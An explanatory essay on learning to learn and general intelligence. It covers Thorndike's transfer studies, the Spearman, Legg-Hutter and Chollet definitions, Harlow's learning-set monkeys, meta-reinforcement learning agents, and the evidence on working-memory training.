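# Learning to learn and general intelligence in people and machines

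## What it means to learn better and what it means to be more intelligent

Learning to learn means becoming faster or better at learning new tasks because of experience with earlier ones. Someone who has learned four languages usually finds the fifth easier, partly because of shared vocabulary and partly because she knows how to drill verbs and when to stop translating in her head. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades in animals, schoolchildren and adults, and computer scientists now design software to show it too.

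A person, an animal or an AI system that gets better at learning may have become more capable in general, or only better at learning one family of tasks. Which is true depends partly on evidence and partly on what "general intelligence" means, and the leading definitions lead to different answers for the same learner.

### Learning on two levels

Meta-learning is the machine-learning form of learning to learn. It trains a program across many tasks so that new ones take less data or experience. For example, a program might have to tell apart five unfamiliar written characters after seeing one example of each. In the inner loop, the program learns this single task by adjusting itself to the five examples, and its designers then score it on new drawings of the same characters. The outer loop uses the score to change how the inner loop learns. It may alter the starting values of the network's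 weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the rule by which the inner loop changes them. This process repeats thousands of times with different sets of five characters. If the training works, the program needs very few examples to learn characters that were not in its training.

The task distribution is the set of tasks together with how often each kind occurs. A program trained only on alphabets has learned to learn alphabets, and it may or may not have learned to learn anything else.

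Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes the same nesting in living things. Evolution is the slowest level and supplies basic expectations about objects and space. Within a lifetime, a person learns how cities are generally laid out. At the fastest level, she finds a particular restaurant in a town she has never visited, and what was learned at the slower levels lets her do it quickly. On this account, experience speeds up later learning by supplying good assumptions, which narrow what the learner has to consider.

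Wang also counts metacognition as a form of human meta-learning. Metacognition is knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking and learning, as when a student notices that she hasn't taken in a page and rereads it. Teachers can train it directly by having pupils plan their work, check their progress and judge the result. It is a narrower idea than learning to learn, because a learner can get faster without knowing why. Diligent self-monitoring also doesn't guarantee faster learning.

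### What carries over from one task to another

Psychologists call it transfer when training on one task improves performance on another. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, as when playing the violin makes it easier to learn the viola. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the training. An example would be a violinist getting better at algebra by practicing the violin.

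Nineteenth-century educators expected far transfer because of the doctrine of formal discipline. It held that the mind consists of faculties such as memory and reasoning, and that demanding study strengthens a faculty much as exercise strengthens a muscle. Schools justified teaching Latin and mathematics this way, since these subjects would supposedly help students reason better about anything.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this with a design that researchers still use. People take tests on some tasks, train on a different one until they improve, and then repeat the tests. In one experiment people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. In another they guessed the areas of rectangles, between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and learned the true figure after each guess, for a thousand trials or more.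 Their guesses about rectangles improved, but their guesses about other shapes generally improved less, and some people showed no gain on the tests at all. Skill was uneven even within the trained task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42, and the odds were about 7 to 1 that at least some of the jumps in that person's record were not due to chance.

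Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves performance on another only where the two share elements. These elements can be quite abstract. Someone who knows what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can use that to judge a triangle, and someone who has learned that he always guesses low can correct for it everywhere. The results did not support the idea of a general power of observation that grows with use.

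They also noted that their evidence was limited because the retests measured how well people did on the other tasks, not how fast they could have improved at them. This limit matters for learning to learn, because training might make a new task quicker to learn without raising ability at it.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six rival definitions: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. The definitions based on IQ scores, reward and learning efficiency each have a well-known formula, and what a faster learner gains differs from one formula to another.

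The test-score tradition goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and to Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Spearman proposed that a common element runs through all of them, which he called g, the general factor. In its simplest form the model is:

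score on a test = loading × g + specific part

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part is whatever helps on that test and no other, plus chance. If all scores are on the same standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the differences between people's scores on the test that g accounts for. That share is typically 40 to 50 per cent, so a typical test has a loading of about 0.63 to 0.71.

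The g factor is a pattern in the differences between people, so it cannot be found by testing a single mind, though some psychologists, including Linda Gottfredson, equate it with intelligence. The pattern's cause can't be inferred from the pattern alone, and Godfrey Thomson argued as early as 1916 that Spearman's evidence proved less than it seemed to. A general factor also doesn't imply an ability to handle every kind of task. The AI researcher François Chollet compares it with physical fitness, where scores for running, swimming and sit-ups would all correlate, but a very fit person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus.

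A faster learner has more g only if the speed shows up as better scores on many different tests. A gain on one test reflects ability specific to that test. Most IQ tests are also static, meaning they pose one-off problems and give no chance to improve with feedback, so a quick learner with little schooling may do badly on them.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit a dog or a computer as well as a person. They boiled dozens of earlier definitions down to one sentence, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the sentence into a formula:

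Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning whatever acts, and μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so Υ is the agent's average performance across environments, with simpler ones counting more. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very low Υ because it collects plenty of reward in chess, a fairly complicated environment, and almost none elsewhere.

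Learning speed matters in this formula only through its effect on reward. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick one leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and then stays ahead. Which agent is better depends on how heavily early reward is weighted relative to late reward. Fast learners will usually collect more reward, since agents don't know the environments at the outset. But because only reward counts, Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be just as intelligent as an ingenious learner if it collected the same reward.

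The weighting is the part most open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. That appeal is the only ground for favouring simple environments. The measure is also hard to use in practice, because no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that any usable test has to approximate the measure.

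Chollet starts from a complaint about what AI researchers had been celebrating. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that unlimited practice or unlimited built-in knowledge can buy any level of skill at a known task, so skill alone tells us little about a machine. He identifies intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains for a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Each task contributes, roughly:

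value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task. Skill is the level the learner has to reach. Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been enough in training. Priors are the relevant information the learner starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it takes in while learning. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the information in a working solution. The measure averages these contributions over a chosen scope of tasks. A learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets less credit.

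On this definition, faster learning is greater intelligence unless the speed comes from an equal increase in prior knowledge of the task. Suppose a learner starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.6 to reach the required level. The denominator, priors plus experience, is 0.8. After some training, it needs only half the experience, 0.3. If its priors are still 0.2, the denominator has dropped to 0.5, and at equal difficulty its efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.6. If the training instead consisted of telling it things about the task, so that its priors are now 0.5, the denominator is still 0.8 and its efficiency has not changed.

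Whether training has made a learner more intelligent then depends on what the learner gained from it. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a fair test has to control for, from assumptions about how to learn, which he says are intelligence itself. In a footnote he concedes that the border is subjective, because knowledge also makes learning easier. This makes it hard to judge a case of learning to learn. A pupil who has become quick at geometry problems may have acquired a better way of learning or more facts about triangles, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

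Other writers doubt that intelligence is only learning efficiency. A surgeon who stopped learning years ago, for example, has not become stupid. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) treats learning efficiency as a flow rather than a stock, and argues that a finished AI system that no longer learns has a current efficiency of zero but still has some intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet put his definition into practice with the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

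Efficient learning does not seem to imply general learning, because a learner can be very efficient within a small scope and useless outside it. This is why Chollet insists on stating the scope first. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that efficient learning does imply general learning, because a more efficient learner can acquire a broader range of skills.

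*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes a looser view and recommends judging generality by how much something can learn, not by how much it knows. In its example, Alice and Beth are new to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her usual drives, but Beth can get anywhere, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. The advice is sensible, but it does not include a numerical measure of generality, and according to the page, nobody yet has a mature formal theory of it.

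### Why no method of learning is best at everything

Some researchers deny that general intelligence exists, and they often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

A simple example shows why. If each day is either wet or dry, there are eight possible records of three days. Suppose a forecaster sees the first two days and has to predict the third. One who always predicts the same weather as the second day is right in four of the eight records, and one who always predicts a change is right in the other four. No other rule can do better across all eight, because for every record that ends wet there is one with the same first two days that ends dry. But in a place where weather tends to persist, the first forecaster will be right more often. One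 learning method is better than another only on some class of problems, the ones that fit its assumptions.

Human ability also depends on the task. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He concludes that general intelligence comes in degrees and that any description of it must state the range of tasks it covers.

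Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not affect their definition, since they do not weight every environment equally. That is correct, but it means their definition depends heavily on the choice of weights. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly argued over a similar question, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers a system general if its design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This standard covers what a learner could eventually learn but leaves out how long that would take, and blindly trying every possible answer would also succeed eventually.

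### Two invented learners and four quantities

Most of the differences between these definitions involve four quantities. Starting performance is how well a learner does a task before practicing it. Speed of improvement is how quickly practice raises that performance. The ceiling is the level at which further practice stops helping. Breadth is the number of unrelated tasks on which the learner starts, improves and levels off in the same way.

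Two invented learners, Nora and Paul, practice a task scored out of 100. Nora starts at 60 and has a ceiling of 80. Each practice session closes a tenth of the gap between her current score and that ceiling. Paul starts at 20, has a ceiling of 90, and closes three tenths of his gap each session.

| Practice sessions | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
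| 5 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| 10 | 73.0 | 88.0 |
| 20 | 77.6 | 89.9 |

Both tests are correct, even though Nora leads Paul by 40 points on the first day and Paul leads Nora by 15 points after ten sessions.

We can compare breadth by giving Nora and Paul the same ten unrelated tasks. Nora's pattern holds on all ten, but Paul's holds on only two. On the other eight, he starts at 20 and in each session closes a twentieth of the remaining gap to his ceiling of 50. After ten sessions he scores about 32 on each of those eight, so his average over the ten tasks is 43.2, compared with Nora's 73.0.

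Nora would get the higher estimate of g on an ordinary battery of tests taken without practice, and Paul's quickness would not show up in the results.

For Legg and Hutter's measure, suppose that each task gives its reward once, at session ten, in proportion to the score. With equal weights, Nora averages 73.0 and Paul 43.2. But if the two tasks that suit Paul have descriptions four bits shorter than the rest, each of those two gets sixteen times the weight of each remaining task. Paul's weighted average then rises to 76.8 and he overtakes Nora, although neither of them has learned anything more.

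Chollet's measure requires a fixed level of skill, say 70. On the two tasks that suit Paul, he reaches it in four sessions and Nora in seven. His low start suggests that he knew less, which would count further in his favour. He never reaches 70 on the other eight tasks, so they add nothing to his total. We can use one divided by the number of sessions as a crude stand-in for efficiency, leaving out prior knowledge and difficulty. Paul then averages 0.25 to Nora's 0.14 over the two tasks, but 0.05 to her 0.14 over all ten, so which of them counts as more intelligent depends on the scope of tasks.

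A training programme can change any of the four quantities without changing the others. Teaching Paul some facts about a task would raise his starting performance on it. Teaching him how to practise might help him learn faster, on that task or on many. Thorndike and Woodworth's retests measured people's performance on tasks they had not practised, but did not measure how fast they learned.

A single score is not enough to distinguish these changes. A third learner with Paul's ceiling of 90 who starts at 70 and closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each session would also score 78.2 after five sessions. But Paul's gain from practice is 58.2 points, while the third learner's is 8.2. This gain is a learner's performance after experience with a task minus what the same learner would achieve without that experience.

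## Harlow's monkeys and the neural network that repeated their result

In 1949, Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, published experiments measuring how quickly rhesus monkeys learned new tasks, which Thorndike and Woodworth's retests had not measured. *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s* (Thomas, 1999) recounts that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had argued in 1942 that a subject who goes through a series of similar learning experiments should learn faster in each successive one. Bateson sketched the curves he expected but thought such experiments would be almost impossible to carry out.

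### Harlow's experiment

The monkeys worked at the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, a cage facing a tray with small food wells. According to a memoir of Harlow from the National Academies, he and his colleagues built it to test different species in a uniform way. On each trial the experimenter covered two wells with two different-looking objects, only one of which hid food. The monkey moved one object and took any food underneath. The experimenter then hid the tray, reset the objects' left and right positions at random, and began the next trial. The food stayed with the same object throughout a problem. After a set number of trials the experimenter brought out two new objects, and the monkey had to learn again which one hid the food.

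Eight monkeys worked through 344 of these problems. The first 32 problems lasted 50 trials each, and most of the later ones lasted six. A monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem, so the second trial is the earliest that can show learning. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that on the first eight problems the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They improved gradually, and on the last 112 problems they were right more than 90 per cent of the time on that trial. Harlow called this change the formation of a learning set.

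The monkeys still started each new problem at 50 per cent correct, but they improved faster as they did more problems, until one trial was usually enough. They could not have done this by remembering which objects hid food, because every problem used a new pair. They were not just getting used to the apparatus either, since monkeys in these experiments normally practise moving objects for food beforehand.

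### The rule and its limits

The best strategy is to keep choosing an object if it had food under it and otherwise switch to the other one. Psychologists call this win-stay, lose-shift. It doesn't depend on which objects are used, so it works on all 344 problems. In a six-trial problem it yields 5.5 rewards on average, half a reward from the first guess and one from each of the five later trials.

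The rule works so well because a single choice reveals which object hides the food throughout one of Harlow's problems. Suppose instead that one object hides food on 60 per cent of trials and the other on 40 per cent. A monkey following the rule would abandon the better object every time it found no food there. It would find food on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random and 60 per cent for always choosing the better object. If the food always moved to the other object after a success, the monkey would choose the wrong object after every success.

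Medin reviews a set of two-trial experiments that trained monkeys on problems of that last kind. One group had to choose the same object again after a reward, and another had to switch. Two more groups learned after finding nothing, one to stay with the object and the other to switch. Monkeys could learn all four rules, but staying after a reward was by far the hardest, and in a few experiments they never learned it. So two monkeys that have both learned to learn can still make opposite choices in the same situation.

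The improvement carried over only partly, even between closely related problems. In a reversal problem, the experimenter moves the food to the other object partway through. Win-stay, lose-shift still works, apart from one unavoidable error at the switch. Monkeys with a learning set for objects learn reversals faster than beginners, but not as fast as they would if they were simply applying the rule. Three monkeys that had practised 168 colour problems began at chance on the second trial of form problems, though their second learning set developed faster than their first. Chimpanzees did better. After many reversals of a single problem, they handled new pairs of objects efficiently from the start.

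The variety of practice also mattered. Monkeys that spent 2,000 trials on just six problems later formed a learning set no faster than monkeys with no training. Another group practised on every pairing of four objects, so the same object was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. These monkeys immediately did very well on new objects, probably because their practice didn't reward memorising which objects were right.

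Medin doubted that the monkeys had an abstract rule. Late in training they did better after a wrong first choice than after a right one, although both outcomes carry the same information. In his alternative theory, rewards from earlier problems lead a monkey to expect food from any similar object. The monkey expects food from both new objects, so this expectation doesn't favour the correct one, but it draws attention to the objects and away from irrelevant cues such as left and right. A small difference between the objects is then enough to determine the choice. A computer simulation of the theory produced typical learning-set curves and the same pattern of errors. A curve like Harlow's is therefore weak evidence of abstract understanding, although the simulation doesn't prove that monkeys learn the way Medin proposed.

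Harlow wrote that his monkeys had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem", but discrimination problems are a narrow kind of task. His definition of a learning set, which Thomas (2012) quotes in *Learning set formation and conceptualization*, covers only "the situations the animal frequently encounters".

### Ranking species by how fast they form learning sets

The apparatus made it easy to give the same problems to other animals, and psychologists began to treat the speed of forming a learning set as a measure of a species' intelligence. In 1965 the psychologist John Warren published a well-known graph with rhesus monkeys at the top, smaller monkeys and cats below them, and rats and squirrels near the bottom. In 1977 Riddell and Corl reported correlations between species' learning-set scores and measures of their brains. The ranking looked plausible, which probably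 helped it spread.

But most of the problems were visual, and rats depend heavily on smell. In 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz showed that rats readily form learning sets when the cues are odours. Thomas and his co-workers also found excellent odour learning sets in rats, in experiments from 1988 and 1998. Thomas concluded that these results cast serious doubt on the supposed link with brain measures. Louis Herman found a similar effect of the sense tested in bottlenose dolphins, which did poorly with visual problems and very well with sounds.

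Small changes to the equipment can also make a rhesus monkey seem slow to learn. According to Medin, moving the visual cue even slightly away from the spot that the monkey touches severely impairs its learning. In one unpublished experiment, Harlow and a colleague placed the first object over the centre well, which they had otherwise used only to accustom the animals to the task, and the monkeys learned almost nothing from finding food there. A low score can therefore result from slow learning, a poorly perceived cue or a misleading layout, and giving every species identical problems doesn't show which is responsible.

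### A network that learns after its weights are frozen

Sixty-seven years after Harlow's paper, two groups of AI researchers tried to give programs the kind of fast learning his monkeys had shown. They worked with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results instead of supplying correct answers. The method was very slow; Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that a leading program needed nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari video game, while a person needed about two hours. *RL²* and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in the same month, proposed essentially the same remedy, known as meta-reinforcement learning.

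Both groups used a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own internal activity back into itself at each step, so that the activity can carry a memory of what has happened. A simple case is a choice between two slot machines with unknown rates of paying out. Training then goes as follows:

1. The software creates a new pair of machines with random payout rates and clears the network's internal activity.
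2. The network chooses a machine. On the next step it receives, as input, which machine it chose and what that machine paid.
3. It plays the same pair for 100 turns, and each result changes its internal activity.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes small changes to the weights, in the direction that raises total reward over the 100 turns.
5. The software repeats this with new pairs, 20,000 times in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the network on pairs it has never met.

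In the fourth step, the network comes to learn in a new way. A network that always picks the left machine gets an average payout, because that machine is as likely to be the worse one as the better one. A network whose activity keeps track of results can try both machines and settle on the better one, so it earns more. Over many pairs, the changes to the weights favour the second behaviour. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the method, points out that nobody programs the network to explore, and that exploration comes only from the aim of collecting as much reward as possible over the whole series. The outer loop is the slow adjustment of weights, and the inner loop is the fast change in activity, though both take place in one network.

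With the weights frozen, any improvement on a new pair has to come from changes in the network's activity. When Wang and colleagues stopped giving the network the reward from each choice as an input, it did no better than chance.

The learned procedure could be very good. Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this sort of problem. With five machines and ten turns, the network averaged 6.7 rewards, the Gittins index 6.6 and random choice 5.0. With 50 machines and 500 turns, the network fell behind, averaging 438.9 rewards to the index's 463.7. The same design matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices, so the network was capable of more and the weakness lay in the outer loop.

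The procedure also depended on the tasks used in training. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of machines whose payout rates always added up to one, so a low rate on one meant a high rate on the other. They trained other networks on pairs with unrelated rates. The first group did better on linked pairs but worse on unrelated ones, apparently because it relied on a link that wasn't there. Within the linked family, networks trained on easy pairs, with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, also did well on hard ones, with rates of 0.4 and 0.6, but training on the hard pairs carried over relatively poorly to the rest.

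In another of their experiments, the network had to give up reward to get information. It chose among eleven machines. One paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount it paid revealed which machine paid 5. A blind guess among the first ten paid 1.4 on average, while the eleventh paid only 0.55. Given five turns, the trained network played the eleventh machine first and then always chose the one that paid 5. Two standard methods did not use this information. The network's strategy goes well beyond win-stay, lose-shift, but it is also a procedure for one family of tasks, and it would waste a turn if the eleventh machine's payout did not identify the best machine.

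### Repeating Harlow's curve

Harlow's problem is a linked pair of slot machines, one that always pays out and one that never does, so it suits this method well. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, turned it into a task on a simulated screen. The network first had to hold its gaze on a central cross. Two photographs then appeared, and it chose one by turning towards it. Choosing one picture earned 1 point, and choosing the other lost 1 point. The pair stayed the same for six trials, with left and right shuffled, and then a new pair replaced it. They trained the network on 1,000 pictures, froze its weights, and tested it on 1,000 others.

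Early in training, the networks improved slowly or not at all within a block of six trials. By the end of training, they were at chance on the first trial and near perfect from the second onwards, as Harlow's monkeys had been. They did just as well when the unrewarded picture changed on every trial, although Medin reports that a comparable change made the problems harder for monkeys.

The networks' learning curves match the monkeys' in shape, but this is not much evidence of how long either took to learn. Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published curve averages those 14. Wang and colleagues also aligned the networks by stage of progress, from when each rose above chance to when it neared its ceiling, because some took far longer than others. Training ran to about 100,000 blocks on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, or some three million blocks in total, compared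 with 344 problems for a monkey. The comparison is partly unfair to the networks, because they began with random weights and spent much of their early training learning to see pictures and face the screen, which a monkey can do before it enters a laboratory.

The 2018 paper also proposes that dopamine, a chemical that signals unexpected reward, slowly trains the brain's prefrontal cortex, which then learns new tasks quickly through its own activity. The simulation shows that this arrangement is enough to produce Harlow's effect, but not that monkeys learn this way, and Medin's much simpler model also reproduced the typical curves.

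### From two pictures to a world of tasks

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tried the method on a far larger family of tasks. Their program, the Adaptive Agent, acts in a simulated 3D world that can generate more than 10^40 tasks. The rules vary from task to task, and the agent may have to discover them by experiment. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the sphere into a purple cube. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory of earlier attempts until the task changes.

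A plain recurrent network could not learn to adapt in this world, so the team used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can look back directly at stored moments from earlier attempts. The team also chose training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, since most random tasks were too hard or too easy to teach it much. The main agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. If each step is one observation, and the agent makes 7.5 observations a second, that is more than 400 years of play.

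The team then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Its score rose with repeated attempts on over 80 per cent of the tasks. On the first attempt, it did about as well as a comparison agent that had trained only on single attempts. The training had therefore made the agent improve more with practice without changing its first-attempt performance.

The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both the agent and people. Both improved on most of the tasks, and the agent's median score rose with repeated attempts at least as steeply as the players' scores did, especially over the first few attempts. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing rates of improvement is safer than comparing the scores themselves.

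Among the exceptions was a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which people could solve and the agent could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. Human demonstrations helped with some tasks, but they could not make up for what was missing from the training tasks. Agents that had trained with at most six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13, and training with up to 24 attempts, together with a longer memory, largely removed that limit. A larger pool of training tasks also led to better scores on new ones. In all these respects, the agent's ability to learn was limited roughly to what its training tasks covered, which was still much more than win-stay, lose-shift.

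The 2026 review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* still treats the Adaptive Agent as the culmination of this line of work. After the Adaptive Agent, DeepMind took a different approach with SIMA 2, a 2025 agent for 3D games built on its Gemini language model. Language models also improve at a task without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. But they start the task with a vast amount of knowledge, so an agent like SIMA 2 raises Chollet's problem of distinguishing better learning from prior knowledge.

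## Memory training and action video games

Harlow's monkeys, and the networks that reproduced their curve, got quicker at one family of tasks. Some psychologists have hoped that the right mental exercise would improve people's thinking in general. Thorndike and Woodworth's results counted against this hope in 1901, but researchers revived it in the 2000s, using computer programs instead of Latin grammar. Some had people practise a demanding memory task, and others had them play fast shooting games. Supporters of the memory task claim that it makes people better at solving new problems straight away. Leading researchers on shooting games now claim that players start a new task no better than other people but learn it faster, which is closer to Harlow's effect.

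### The dual n-back task

Working memory is the ability to briefly hold information in mind and use it, as in mental arithmetic. People with more of it tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. These tests have high loadings on g, so a gain in fluid intelligence would be a good sign that people had become more capable in general.

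In the dual n-back task, a person hears a letter and sees a square on a screen every three seconds. She must respond when the letter matches the one from n steps earlier, and also when the square is where it was n steps earlier. If n is 2, for example, she should respond to the third letter in the series C, T, C, and then compare the fourth letter with T. The program raises n after a good round and lowers it after a poor one, so the task stays hard as she improves.

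Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues had students at the University of Bern practise this task for about 25 minutes a day, and published the results in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008). Separate groups trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and each had a comparison group that took the same intelligence tests before and after but did no training. The tests showed a grid of abstract patterns with one missing, and people had to find the missing piece. The trained groups improved more than the comparison groups. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the training explained 7 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores. The gain also seemed to grow with the number of days. Jaeggi and colleagues concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence without practising intelligence tests. Several commercial brain-training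 programs adopted the task.

*No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013) examined this result before trying to repeat it. The 2008 paper had pooled four small studies, two of which found a benefit. Some groups had only seven or eight people. The 8-day groups took a different reasoning test from the rest, and the 19-day groups had 20 minutes for theirs, while the 12-day and 17-day groups had only 10. The apparent effect of extra days could therefore come partly from differences in the tests and time limits.

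Jaeggi's team ran a larger follow-up in 2010. On one pattern test, the n-back group improved by 0.98 standard deviations and an untrained group by 0.10. On a second test of the same kind, the gains were 0.49 and 0.29, a difference that chance could explain. If the students' fluid intelligence had grown, both tests should have shown it.

### A comparison with equally hard practice

In the experiment by Redick and colleagues, 24 young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Another 29 spent the same number of sessions searching a crowded screen for a letter F and reporting which way it faced. Both tasks got harder as people improved. The search practice took as much time and effort as the n-back practice but was unlikely to improve working memory, because earlier research on more than 500 people had found no link between working memory and visual search. This made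 the search group an active control group, meaning one that practises something irrelevant. A further 20 people did no training between tests and formed a passive control group.

Everyone took 17 tests before, midway through and after the training. Eight measured fluid intelligence, three measured multitasking, and two each measured working memory, acquired knowledge and perceptual speed. If the practice raised g, scores should have improved most on the tests with the highest g loadings.

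Both trained groups got better at what they practised, and 22 of the 24 n-back trainees reached a higher n in the last session than in the first. But the n-back trainees did not improve reliably more than the control groups on any of the 17 tests, including the two tests of working memory. Yet they were more likely than the others to think that their memory and intelligence had improved, and 10 of the 23 who answered said that the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with 5 of the other 49 people.

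The experiment was large enough to detect a medium or large effect, such as the one from 2008, but it could have missed a small one. Three of the reasoning tests were also too easy to leave much room for improvement.

Other trials have had similar results. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults who did 20 sessions of dual n-back were still better at it six months later, but they had not improved on any other test relative to untrained people. In *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training* (Goghari and Lawlor-Savage, 2017), people over 65 played either memory games or logic games for eight weeks. In one of the logic games, players had to choose the missing piece of a pattern, much as in standard tests of fluid intelligence. The training still produced no measurable gain on such a test, although these healthy volunteers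 may already have been close to their best.

### How the control group changes the result

Researchers pool many small studies in meta-analyses to look for effects that a single study would miss. They usually express an effect in standard deviations. On the IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 equals 3 points.

Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme published a meta-analysis of working-memory training in 2013, and Redick and colleagues give its main results. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) covered 87 publications in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* lists their effect sizes for adults. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) looked at children and young adolescents.

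| Outcome and year of the meta-analysis | Effect against active controls | Effect against passive controls |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal ability, all ages (2013) | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-verbal ability, adults (2016) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Non-verbal ability, n-back training only (2016) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Far transfer, children (2017) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Other memory tasks, children (2017) | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The usual explanation for the gap is that passive controls don't rule out a placebo effect. Trainees and passive controls both take the tests twice, so any gain from familiarity should cancel out. But people who have spent ten hours on hard mental exercises may expect to do better and try harder on the second test. Suppose trainees gain 6 points, people who practised an irrelevant but equally hard task also gain 6, and people who did no exercises gain 3. The training seems to add 3 points when trainees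 are compared with the passive group, but nothing when they are compared with the active group.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, say that an active control task should be as demanding and convincing as the training, and lack only the ingredient that is supposed to help. Many studies don't meet this standard. One laboratory in Padua, which reported unusually large benefits for older adults, often had its control group fill in biographical questionnaires.

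The choice of control group matters much less for other memory tasks, where children gained about 0.45 with either type of control group. Near transfer therefore seems to be real, and expectation is a poor explanation for it. It can also be very narrow. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, found that practice on one type of memory task helped with similar tasks that used different material, but not with other kinds of task. A meta-analysis described in *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* found noteworthy transfer from n-back practice only to other n-back tasks.

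Falling scores in a control group can also inflate an effect. If trainees gain 1 point and the control group happens to lose 3, the measured effect of training is 4 points. For four of the five largest effects among the adult studies in the 2016 analysis, the control group's scores fell by more than the trainees' scores rose. All five effects came from groups of fewer than 20 people who took a single test of non-verbal ability.

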